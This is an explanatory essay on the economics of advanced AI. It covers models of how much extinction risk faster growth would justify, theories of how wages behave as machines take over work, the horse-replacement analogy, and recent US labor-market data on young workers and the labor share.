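Faster progress may also carry a risk of catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models how much risk the gains would justify if AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but might first cause human extinction. In the model, the acceptable risk depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling improves it half as much as the previous one, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

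The highest extinction risk worth accepting in the model is:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The acceptable risk in the table equals 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is the value of the future without AI and U₁ is its value if AI goes well. Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and measures value in years of present consumption per person. When γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 325. Faster growth raises this to only 342, and infinite consumption would raise it to 350, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. Faster growth combined with a cut in the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year raises it to 458. Longer life justifies more risk because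 it gives people more years to enjoy, which is also what extinction would take away.

Jones's model assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth and the longer life. Someone who expected to gain almost nothing would face the same extinction risk, and so should accept almost no risk. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and would accept less risk.

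Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful AI would raise this to about 1,400 years by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching AI immediately then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so the break-even risk is 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same formula would give 33 percent.

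The result changes considerably if the treatments might not reach everyone. Say a person has 40 years left, AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and the new medicine adds 20 years for those who get it. If the person is sure to get it, they can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54 years, compared with 40 without AI. With a one-in-five chance of getting it, they can expect 0.9 × (40 + 0.2 × 20) = 39.6 years, slightly less than 40. AI raises their expected years only if that chance is above about 22 percent. For someone with only 10 years left, the threshold is about 6 percent, which fits Bostrom's view that the old and the sick should generally want AI sooner.

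This calculation ignores the quality of the extra years and assumes that each year is worth as much as the last. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. The calculation also ignores who gets the years. By this measure, certain death for 97 percent of people would be worthwhile if the other 3 percent each lived 1,400 years. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that life-years leave out other things people value, such as their children's lives. The paper considers concern for relatives, but suggests that the effects of this concern on timing roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents to live.

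People can also usually delay a launch rather than give it up. In Bostrom's later models, safety research reduces the risk while people wait, but some die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die waiting for a launch they would have survived. The two effects nearly balance, and the best wait under his formula is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is about nine years. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly toward AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

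In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out people not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he did count them, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

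## What happens to wages when machines can do all work

Cheaper goods help only people who can pay for them, and most adults pay out of wages. Machines have taken over one kind of work after another for two centuries, yet wages have risen enormously. The usual explanation is that machines left plenty of work for people and made it more valuable. A carpenter with a power saw cuts wood faster, so he finishes more for each hour he spends on the measuring and fitting that the saw cannot do. Cheaper goods also leave buyers with money for other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. As the economist Alex Imas notes in *What will be scarce?*, about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, but the workers no longer needed on farms found jobs in factories and then in services.

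David Autor, an economist at MIT, describes a race between the jobs that technology removes and the jobs that it improves or creates, according to Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*. Workers have kept up so far partly because nobody has completely automated anything. In a 2026 conversation hosted by Patel, the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labor, counting the people who made the parts and the factory equipment. Labor has remained a bottleneck, and a bottleneck becomes more valuable as everything around it becomes more plentiful, but AGI would remove this one.

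### When machines take only some of the work

Some workers' wages could fall long before AGI arrives. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace certain workers, such as translators and routine programmers, but not others. A firm will not pay a translator more than it would pay for AI that does the same work, so translators' wages fall as AI gets cheaper, even though total output rises. In the model, the wages of doctors and teachers keep pace with output, and the wages of engineers who can build AI grow faster than output.

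The effect on wages depends largely on which parts of a job machines take over. Imas cites research by Autor and Neil Thompson on bookkeeping and warehouse work. Accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, and the more specialized clerks who remained earned more. Inventory systems took over the hard parts of warehouse work, so more people could do it and pay fell.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the main bottleneck, because AI will produce work much faster than people can verify it. Pay for any work that can be measured would fall toward the cost of the computing needed to do it, while people who could vouch for results and accept liability would earn more. Such people might be scarce, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI would take over. Checking would also stop protecting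 wages if AI could do it well. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it could, because an AI may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, but an AGI that matched people at all work could by definition check as well as they do.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Hanson made an early attempt to model the whole transition in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output in the simplest version is

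Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labor is the number of human workers, H, plus the number of machines that can do the same work, U.

At first these machines cost too much to build, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises in step with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough to be worth building, a person can earn only as much as it costs to use one. If a machine worker costs $100,000, its price halves every two years and the interest rate is 5 percent, using it for a year costs the owner about $34,000 in lost interest and resale value. A person doing the same job therefore also earns about $34,000, falling to about $17,000 two years later.

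With Hanson's deliberately cautious numbers, economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, while wages halve every two years. This result requires that interest rates stay constant, that doubling all inputs less than doubles output, and that people have no special demand for human service. If wages for jobs that only humans could do stayed at 5 percent of output, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise along with it.

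*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the turning point more closely. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks that complement each other. People can do any task, and machines can do more of them as computing advances. Let Φ (phi) be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and A the productivity of both. For the degree of complementarity in the main simulations, output is

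Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

as long as labor is scarce. Automation raises wages by letting plentiful capital do more of the tasks, which increases output. It lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Crowding eventually has the larger effect, and once Φ passes K/(K + L), there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone. Some people then do the same tasks as machines, output becomes A(K + L), and a worker earns A, exactly as much as a unit of capital.

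Wages can fall abruptly. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and stronger complementarity, wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then drop about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent.

Investment works against this, because additional capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulated in four scenarios:

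| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rise about 2% a year, like output |
| AGI in 20 years | All after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

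In the 20-year scenario, output eventually grows 18 percent a year, but the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. A government could prevent this fall by holding back automation from year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

Wages would not fall for all workers at once. When Korinek and Suh let workers' skills vary in their model, pay collapses for those whose hardest tasks machines can do, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more.

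### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Even when machines can do everything, human work keeps some value, because using a machine for one job means not using it for another. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, builds a theory of wages on this point in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

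The theory distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, since leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. They may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

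If all work is bottleneck work and workers have the same skills, output approaches

Y = A·(Q + C·H)

where Q is total computing power, H is the number of workers and C is the computing power needed to replace one worker at the task that is hardest to compute. A is now the output from one unit of computing power. Before AGI, computers and people multiplied each other's output, so more computers made each worker more valuable. In this equation their contributions simply add up, and the wage is A·C, the value of the computing power that a worker saves.

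If replacing an accountant would use computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of output an hour, the accountant earns $40 an hour. People in supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, or firms would automate it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to replace the accountant, but if they improve equally for all kinds of work, each unit of computing power produces proportionally more and the wage stays the same. The accountant's wage falls only if AI improves faster at accounting than at other work.

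The labor share in this model is C·H/(Q + C·H), which tends to zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ for all of humanity. He also cites an estimate that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴, but he puts existing computers at only about 10²¹, based on 2023 data. If computing power tripled every year, it would take about 10 to 15 years to match all human brains, so the labor share might not collapse as soon as AGI arrived.

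Wages can still be good even if their share of output shrinks toward zero. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI if labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. People could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so employers outside it would have to pay them at least that much. In a version of the model where AGI also does scientific research, better technology keeps raising wages, though more slowly than output.

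Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Workers today rely on computers and other equipment, and a zone without AGI would have to compete for anything it could not make itself. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs limited resources such as land, although he expects AGI to expand the supply of those too.

Wages could also fall abruptly during the transition. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a single breakthrough can cut the pay of everyone in an occupation at once. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power is delaying automation.

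### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on AGI and wages, thinks limited resources will eventually push human pay below what a person needs to survive. His argument starts from a simple equation for output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Here A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. The wage equals the marginal product of labor, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Better technology and more capital raise the wage, while more labor lowers it because a is less than 1. AGI that can do any job counts as labor, so a billion AGI workers would affect wages much like a billion immigrants who brought no capital with them.

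Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. If labor grows 1,000-fold and nothing else changes, wages are multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4), which leaves about 6 percent of the original pay. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the multiplier is 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half, so technology would have to double to keep wages from falling.

If wages fell to 6 percent of their previous level, a $60,000 salary would become $3,600. That is still above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, if food and rent cost no more than before. Someone who earned $3,000 would get $180, far below the line.

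AGI workers could multiply much faster than the infrastructure and equipment they work with, which could lower wages. Barnett notes that computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be a monumental task. But AGI could also speed up construction and research, so he thinks wages could plausibly hold steady or rise for many years after AGI is widely used.

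His long-run argument is about land, energy and other resources that investment cannot expand. Because of them, a and b add up to only 0.9 in the example. At that value, technology can compensate for scarcity for a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade, which would multiply A by about 2.7, judging by the past century. That would keep wages steady even if labor and capital both grew about 20,000-fold. But the equation may overstate how long wages would hold up, because it keeps land's share of income constant. If machines cannot find substitutes for land, that share will rise and wages will fall sooner.

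Technology also cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional machine makes land scarcer and lowers wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages stopped falling at subsistence because people who earned less died or had fewer surviving children. AGI workers need only energy and hardware, so they could keep multiplying after wages fell below the cost of feeding a person.

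Barnett guesses there is about a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. These estimates do not follow from the equation. He allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGI with management.

Korinek and Suh also find that wages depend heavily on fixed resources and the automation of research. If a fixed resource earns 10 percent of income, wages in their model peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. If machines instead automate research, wages eventually rise without limit. They expect both effects to matter in reality but do not model them together, so their work does not show which would be stronger.

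### Why wages need not fall

Caselli and Manning (2019) are more optimistic in *Robot arithmetic*. Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. It raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in recent decades.

Wages in a competitive economy can fall only if something that people need for their work, such as equipment or land, becomes more expensive. For example, suppose a village makes everything it consumes, using its own labor and rented equipment. It produces 300 baskets of goods a day and pays 100 in rent, so the villagers keep 200. Robots then transform the economy outside. If the rent falls to 80 baskets, the villagers can carry on as before and keep 220, so nobody can hire them away for less. If demand from the robot economy raises the rent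 to 200 baskets, they keep only 100.

In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the yearly cost of using a unit of capital rises from about 0.16 units of output to 0.5, because capital that can do every task is very productive without people. Adding machines never lowers this cost, since each one is as productive as the last. Machines could become cheaper to buy without helping workers if interest rates rose enough to make the machines more expensive to rent.

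In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Philip Trammell sets out when wages rise or fall as capital becomes plentiful. The answer depends on how well machines replace people, and on what happens to output when labor and capital both double:

| When labor and capital double | Machines are imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Uncertain | Wages fall |
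| Output doubles | Wages rise | Uncertain |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Robots in a single trade would push down the price of its products and its workers' pay. Robots in every trade would lower wages in general only if people and machines hindered each other, for example by competing for land. Natural resources receive a small share of income today, so Trammell thinks it is reasonable to ignore this effect until the economy looks very different. Many people expect wages to fall because they imagine a robot that can do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour would then become valuable, since it could produce as much as the person.

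If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and doubling all inputs doubles output, wages settle at a level that depends on how much a robot costs relative to ordinary equipment. Suppose capital receives a third of income and each worker uses equipment worth $200,000. In Trammell's model, wages stay the same if a robot that can replace a worker costs $400,000. If the robot costs more, wages rise, because much of the new capital goes into equipment that people can use too. If it costs $50,000, wages fall by half. If robots and other equipment become cheaper at the same rate, wages do not change.

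Trammell considers the size of the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model misleading. They had to choose which features of today's economy to hold constant as machines became perfect substitutes for human labor, and a different choice could have produced almost any final wage.

Wages can also fall where the table shows a rise, if owners move capital from equipment that helps people work to factories that run without them. Suppose a third of income in businesses that employ people goes to owners of capital. If automated factories become four times as productive, owners will move capital to them until wages have halved, unless technology has meanwhile doubled what each worker can do. Trammell suggested in an exchange with Barnett that this possibility might make him the more pessimistic of the two.

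The models differ mainly in four assumptions: how fully machines can replace people, how much production depends on fixed resources, how fast technology improves, and whether buyers still want some services from people. That demand for people is largely a matter of taste, and it could support wages even if machines could do everything.

### Services that people want from people

Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them. It includes much of teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts. A doctor's job could belong to it even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. As other goods become cheap, Imas expects people to spend more of their income on this sector. Starbucks, for instance, went back to hiring more baristas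 after deciding that running cafes with fewer staff and more automation had been a mistake.

As broader evidence for this, Imas cites research finding that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of past shifts in spending between farming, manufacturing and services, and that falling prices explain the rest. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. But rich families may pay for schools because they want their children to learn, and until recently only people could teach well. Their spending does not show that they would still choose a human teacher over an equally good machine.

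Imas's experiments test the preference more directly. People bid for art prints described as either human-made or partly made by AI. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and the value of a partly AI-made print by 21 percent. Buyers apparently saw anything made with AI as easy to copy. The results are good evidence that human origin matters in art, where it always has, but they provide little evidence about demand for human workers in fields such as accounting.

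Even a small relational sector could support high wages if output grew enough. If output grew 100-fold, workers receiving 2 percent of it would earn more than three times as much in total as they do now with 60 percent. Imas predicts that demand for human service will keep the labor share well above zero, but not that the share will hold steady.

Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that labor's share of income could in theory even approach 100 percent. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can add at most 1. Once people get nearly all 10 units from machine-made goods, more of those goods would add almost nothing, so they spend nearly all their money on human services.

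Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to approach zero, because people will probably keep finding new things to want from machines. In the conversation with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian in the distant past predicting what people would buy once they were rich. Thinking only of horses, yurts and yogurt, the Mongolian might have expected people to tire of these and spend everything on singers. But people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of output.

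Human services also take up customers' time. Someone with access to entertainment far better than any that exists now might not spend an evening at a human concert even if it were free. Other spending has no natural limit because its purpose is to have more than a rival. Armies may keep buying machine-made weapons, and companies in lawsuits may keep buying machine-made legal work, however much they already have.

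Patel pointed out that demand for human service is also limited by how much people consume, which could be a small part of what the economy produces. Only people prefer to be served by a person, so if owners reinvest most of their income in factories that build more factories, that money doesn't go to baristas or other human service workers.

The wages might also go mainly to a few star performers, or to workers who live near rich customers. Imas warns that the argument works best for rich countries. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a robot in Ohio cannot easily move there to wait tables, and her neighbors may be too poor to pay her much for personal service.

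## Comparative advantage and the comparison with horses

Even if AI became better than people at every job, it might still be worth hiring people for the jobs in which they lag least, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less to make it than others would, even if the others make it faster. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to show that a country can gain by trading with a neighbor that is more productive in every industry. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) applies it to people and AI.

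Suppose an AI can cook 100 meals or draft 50 contracts in an hour, and a person can cook 10 meals or draft one contract. The AI gives up half a contract for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only a tenth of one, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. If the person cooks for an hour, the AI can cook 10 fewer meals and use the six minutes it saves to draft five contracts. The person could have drafted only one in that hour, so both sides gain if the person receives anything between one and five contracts for the cooking.

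Comparative advantage holds however far ahead the AI is, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If a person is a tenth as good as the AI at cooking, an employer can replace an hour of the person's work with six minutes of AI time, and will pay no more than those six minutes cost. If an hour of AI time costs $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If AI is so scarce that an hour costs $1,000, the maximum is $100. With AI at $1 an hour, switching to a job at which the person is half as good as the AI would raise the maximum only to 50 cents.

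An hourly wage of 10 cents would be no hardship if AI time were the only cost of a meal. With AI at $1 an hour, a meal would cost one cent and an hour's pay would buy ten. An hour's pay would also buy ten with AI at $1,000 an hour, because the wage would be $100 and a meal would cost $10. But meals also require ingredients, which take land and energy to produce. If the ingredients cost $1 a meal, then with AI at $1,000 an hour, a meal costs $11 and an hour's pay buys nine. With AI at $1 an hour, a meal costs $1.01, and three meals a day cost about 30 hours' pay.

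The need for space and equipment can lower the ceiling on a person's wage further. Suppose a place in the kitchen rents for $5 an hour. The AI cooks 100 meals in that hour, so each meal costs 5 cents in rent and 1 cent for the AI's time. At 6 cents a meal, the ten meals a person cooks in an hour are worth 60 cents, and the kitchen's owner would lose money even if the person worked for nothing. People would have to find jobs that need very little space or equipment.

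Tabarrok argues that people have already faced similar competition without their work becoming worthless. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport have brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into the average person's labor market. Many less skilled workers now compete with people who are better than them at any job, yet their incomes have risen a great deal. This is possible because skilled people cannot do every job at once. A professor who works on an assembly line, for example, has to give up teaching. Tabarrok expects AGI systems to face limits too, and so to gain by leaving some work to others.

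The weak point in this comparison is that skilled people are scarce partly because each one takes about two decades to raise and train, while copying an AI takes minutes once someone has the chips to run it. Readers of Tabarrok's essay replied that AI could price people out of work without being free, as long as it is easy to copy and cheaper than keeping a person alive. One of them, Charles Dillon, added that markets don't guarantee a living wage even now, since about 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished.

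The dispute is mostly about how scarce AI will stay. If chips and power plants are slow to build while researchers, lawyers and engineers all want more AI time, that time could be expensive for years, and too valuable to use for cooking. But a high price also rewards anyone who builds more chips, and competition should eventually push the price toward the cost of supplying another hour. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If a machine could do the same work on 10 watts, and energy were the scarce input, an employer would have little reason to use it to feed a worker.

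### What happened to horses

Horses are the standard example of workers who were replaced despite comparative advantage. The economist Wassily Leontief began making the comparison in 1966. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their central role in production much as horses had lost theirs to tractors. In a 1982 passage that appears in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that past experience was a poor guide because machines were beginning to take over mental as well as physical work.

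Leontief's warning looked timely in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent, but unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since. The LessWrong essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes similar predictions about horses that also failed at first. A horse towing a barge could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, so some observers of England's canal boom expected horses to lose work, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways then replaced long-distance coaches, and the number running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

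The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's work. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, recorded the decline for the US Department of Agriculture:

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Average change per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −3% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | −6% |
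| 1958 | 3.3 million | −10% |

The decline in farm horses and mules started slowly and sped up as tractors improved. In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs, and later models that worked with interchangeable equipment saved more. In 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

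*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not help horses. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing, and each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If the profit on that hauling is less than the cost of keeping the horse, the farmer is better off without the horse.

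Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that work animals ate the output of about 27 percent of American cropland between 1880 and 1920. Tractors freed that land for other uses, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Cheaper feed probably slowed the decline in horse numbers but did not stop it, perhaps because shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper. People could face the same problem if AI made food and gadgets cheap but rents stayed high.

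### Three claimed differences between people and horses

Tabarrok replied to the comparison in a follow-up essay, *What About the Horses?*. He accepts that nothing guarantees high wages, but gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did.

He first argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one replaced the other at the same rate in every task, while AI will be an imperfect substitute for people. In his account, an engine was about 100 times better than a horse at everything, whereas an AI might be worth 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists. People could then specialize in economics, and each one who did would free AI time for programming. He notes that even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes. When one group's relative pay rises by 10 percent, employers typically cut its relative numbers by a little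 under 20 percent instead of dropping the group altogether.

The advantage of engines over horses varied by task, though. A horse can steer itself, graze and reproduce, and a 1915 tractor sales booklet said that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. In Csorba's figures for 1956, horses still planted about 12 percent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but only about 2 percent of the land sown with grain drills. Horses kept the jobs in which they lagged least only until tractors became cheap and versatile enough to do those as well.

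AI's uneven abilities also protect human pay only while there is some job that AIs don't do at all. Once AIs work as economists too, employers can compare them directly with human economists. If an AI does twice as much work per hour, a human economist can earn at most half of what an hour of the AI's work costs, however good AI is at programming. The evidence on college graduates comes from workers who can't be copied, so it is little help in predicting what happens when one group of workers can be copied at will.

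Tabarrok's second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use technology. Farmers still earn a living after a long fall in food prices because machines such as tractors let each of them grow far more. If AI leads to better tools and more investment, people should become more productive as well.

Horses did benefit from technology for centuries. Canals, better roads and railways all made a horse's work more valuable, until machines could use the roads without horses. Trammell warns that people could likewise lose out if owners moved their capital to factories that run without workers. In a simple model from the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, if capital receives a third of income in the businesses that employ people, those businesses must improve at least a third as fast as the factories to keep wages steady. If the businesses improved by 1.5 percent a year and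 the factories by 10 percent, wages would fall by nearly 3 percent a year and halve in about 25 years.

The environment can also change to suit a new technology. Cities rebuilt their roads for cars, which made horses less useful for trips to the shops even though they were as strong as ever. A commenter on the same essay suggests that a person whose job consists of talking to colleagues might have a similar problem once 99 percent of those colleagues are AIs.

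The third difference is that people own the AIs, while horses owned nothing. Tabarrok expects the owners to spend much of their new income on things that people make or do. He points out that search engines save everyone a great deal of time, and that people spend the savings on restaurant meals and healthcare. By contrast, the income from mechanized farming went mostly to goods that horses could not provide.

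Horses later recovered somewhat because people enjoy having them around. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put their number at about ten million, roughly three times as many as Csorba counted on farms in 1958. Most of their remaining jobs, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse. Human performers and carers may have a similar advantage, but Trammell argues that spending on them has to compete with every new machine-made product. Ownership by itself protects only the owners. People without shares would depend on what the owners liked to buy, and everyone would depend on the AIs remaining human property.

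If AI can do every job and becomes cheap, the first two differences would probably slow the fall in wages rather than prevent it. They matter much more if AI stays expensive or still can't do some work.

### What labor data show so far

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already replacing workers comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, measured by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

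Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 times its starting level instead of 1.10), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

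The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid more of them off. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI, although the data leave out bonuses and stock, and employers are often slow to change salaries.

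Some evidence fits the argument from comparative advantage, which implies that people will shift toward work where AI has less of a lead. Among young workers, growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the losses, so their total employment fell by only about 2 percent. But employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11 percent, so the shift did not fully protect the young.

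Other researchers have proposed causes besides AI. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and could have discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that higher rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the results, partly because the most sensitive jobs, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Lambert and Schindler, using job postings and online professional profiles, found that the link with AI weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the link when they applied a similar method to their payroll data, so the disagreement may come from the different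 data.

Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Jobs more exposed to AI require more education, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. AI may be hurting educated beginners because it is good at what colleges teach, but the pandemic's disruption of schooling could also have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also only 2.2 percentage points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

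The timing supports both sides. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so part of the fall reversed a boom. But the early gain was gone by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that. Tucker's analysis of government employment records shows a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's summary, presents the results as descriptive and leaves open how much AI caused. AI probably explains part of the gap, but both the size of that part and the size of the national gap are still very uncertain.

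Wages have been weak more generally. In November 2026, average hourly pay was 3 percent higher than a year earlier, while prices were about 3.7 percent higher, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Unemployment was only 4 percent, partly because the labor force had shrunk by a million people in a year. A broader measure of pay that includes benefits rose 0.7 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

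The labor share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, because pay grew more slowly than output. Pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, a different measure, fell to 49.6 percent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Both measures include benefits and both are at record lows, which counts against one of Tabarrok's claims. He says the labor share has stayed between 50 and 60 percent for at least 200 years, and that it appears to have fallen since the 1990s only because the statistics miss benefits such as health insurance.

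The decline in the labor share is still weak evidence about AI, because most of it came before AI. Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI.

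Productivity could rise whether AI was helping workers or replacing them. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used horses to criticize the standard measure, which divides total output by the amount of labor. If tractors replace half the horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse doubles, even though no horse plows any better.

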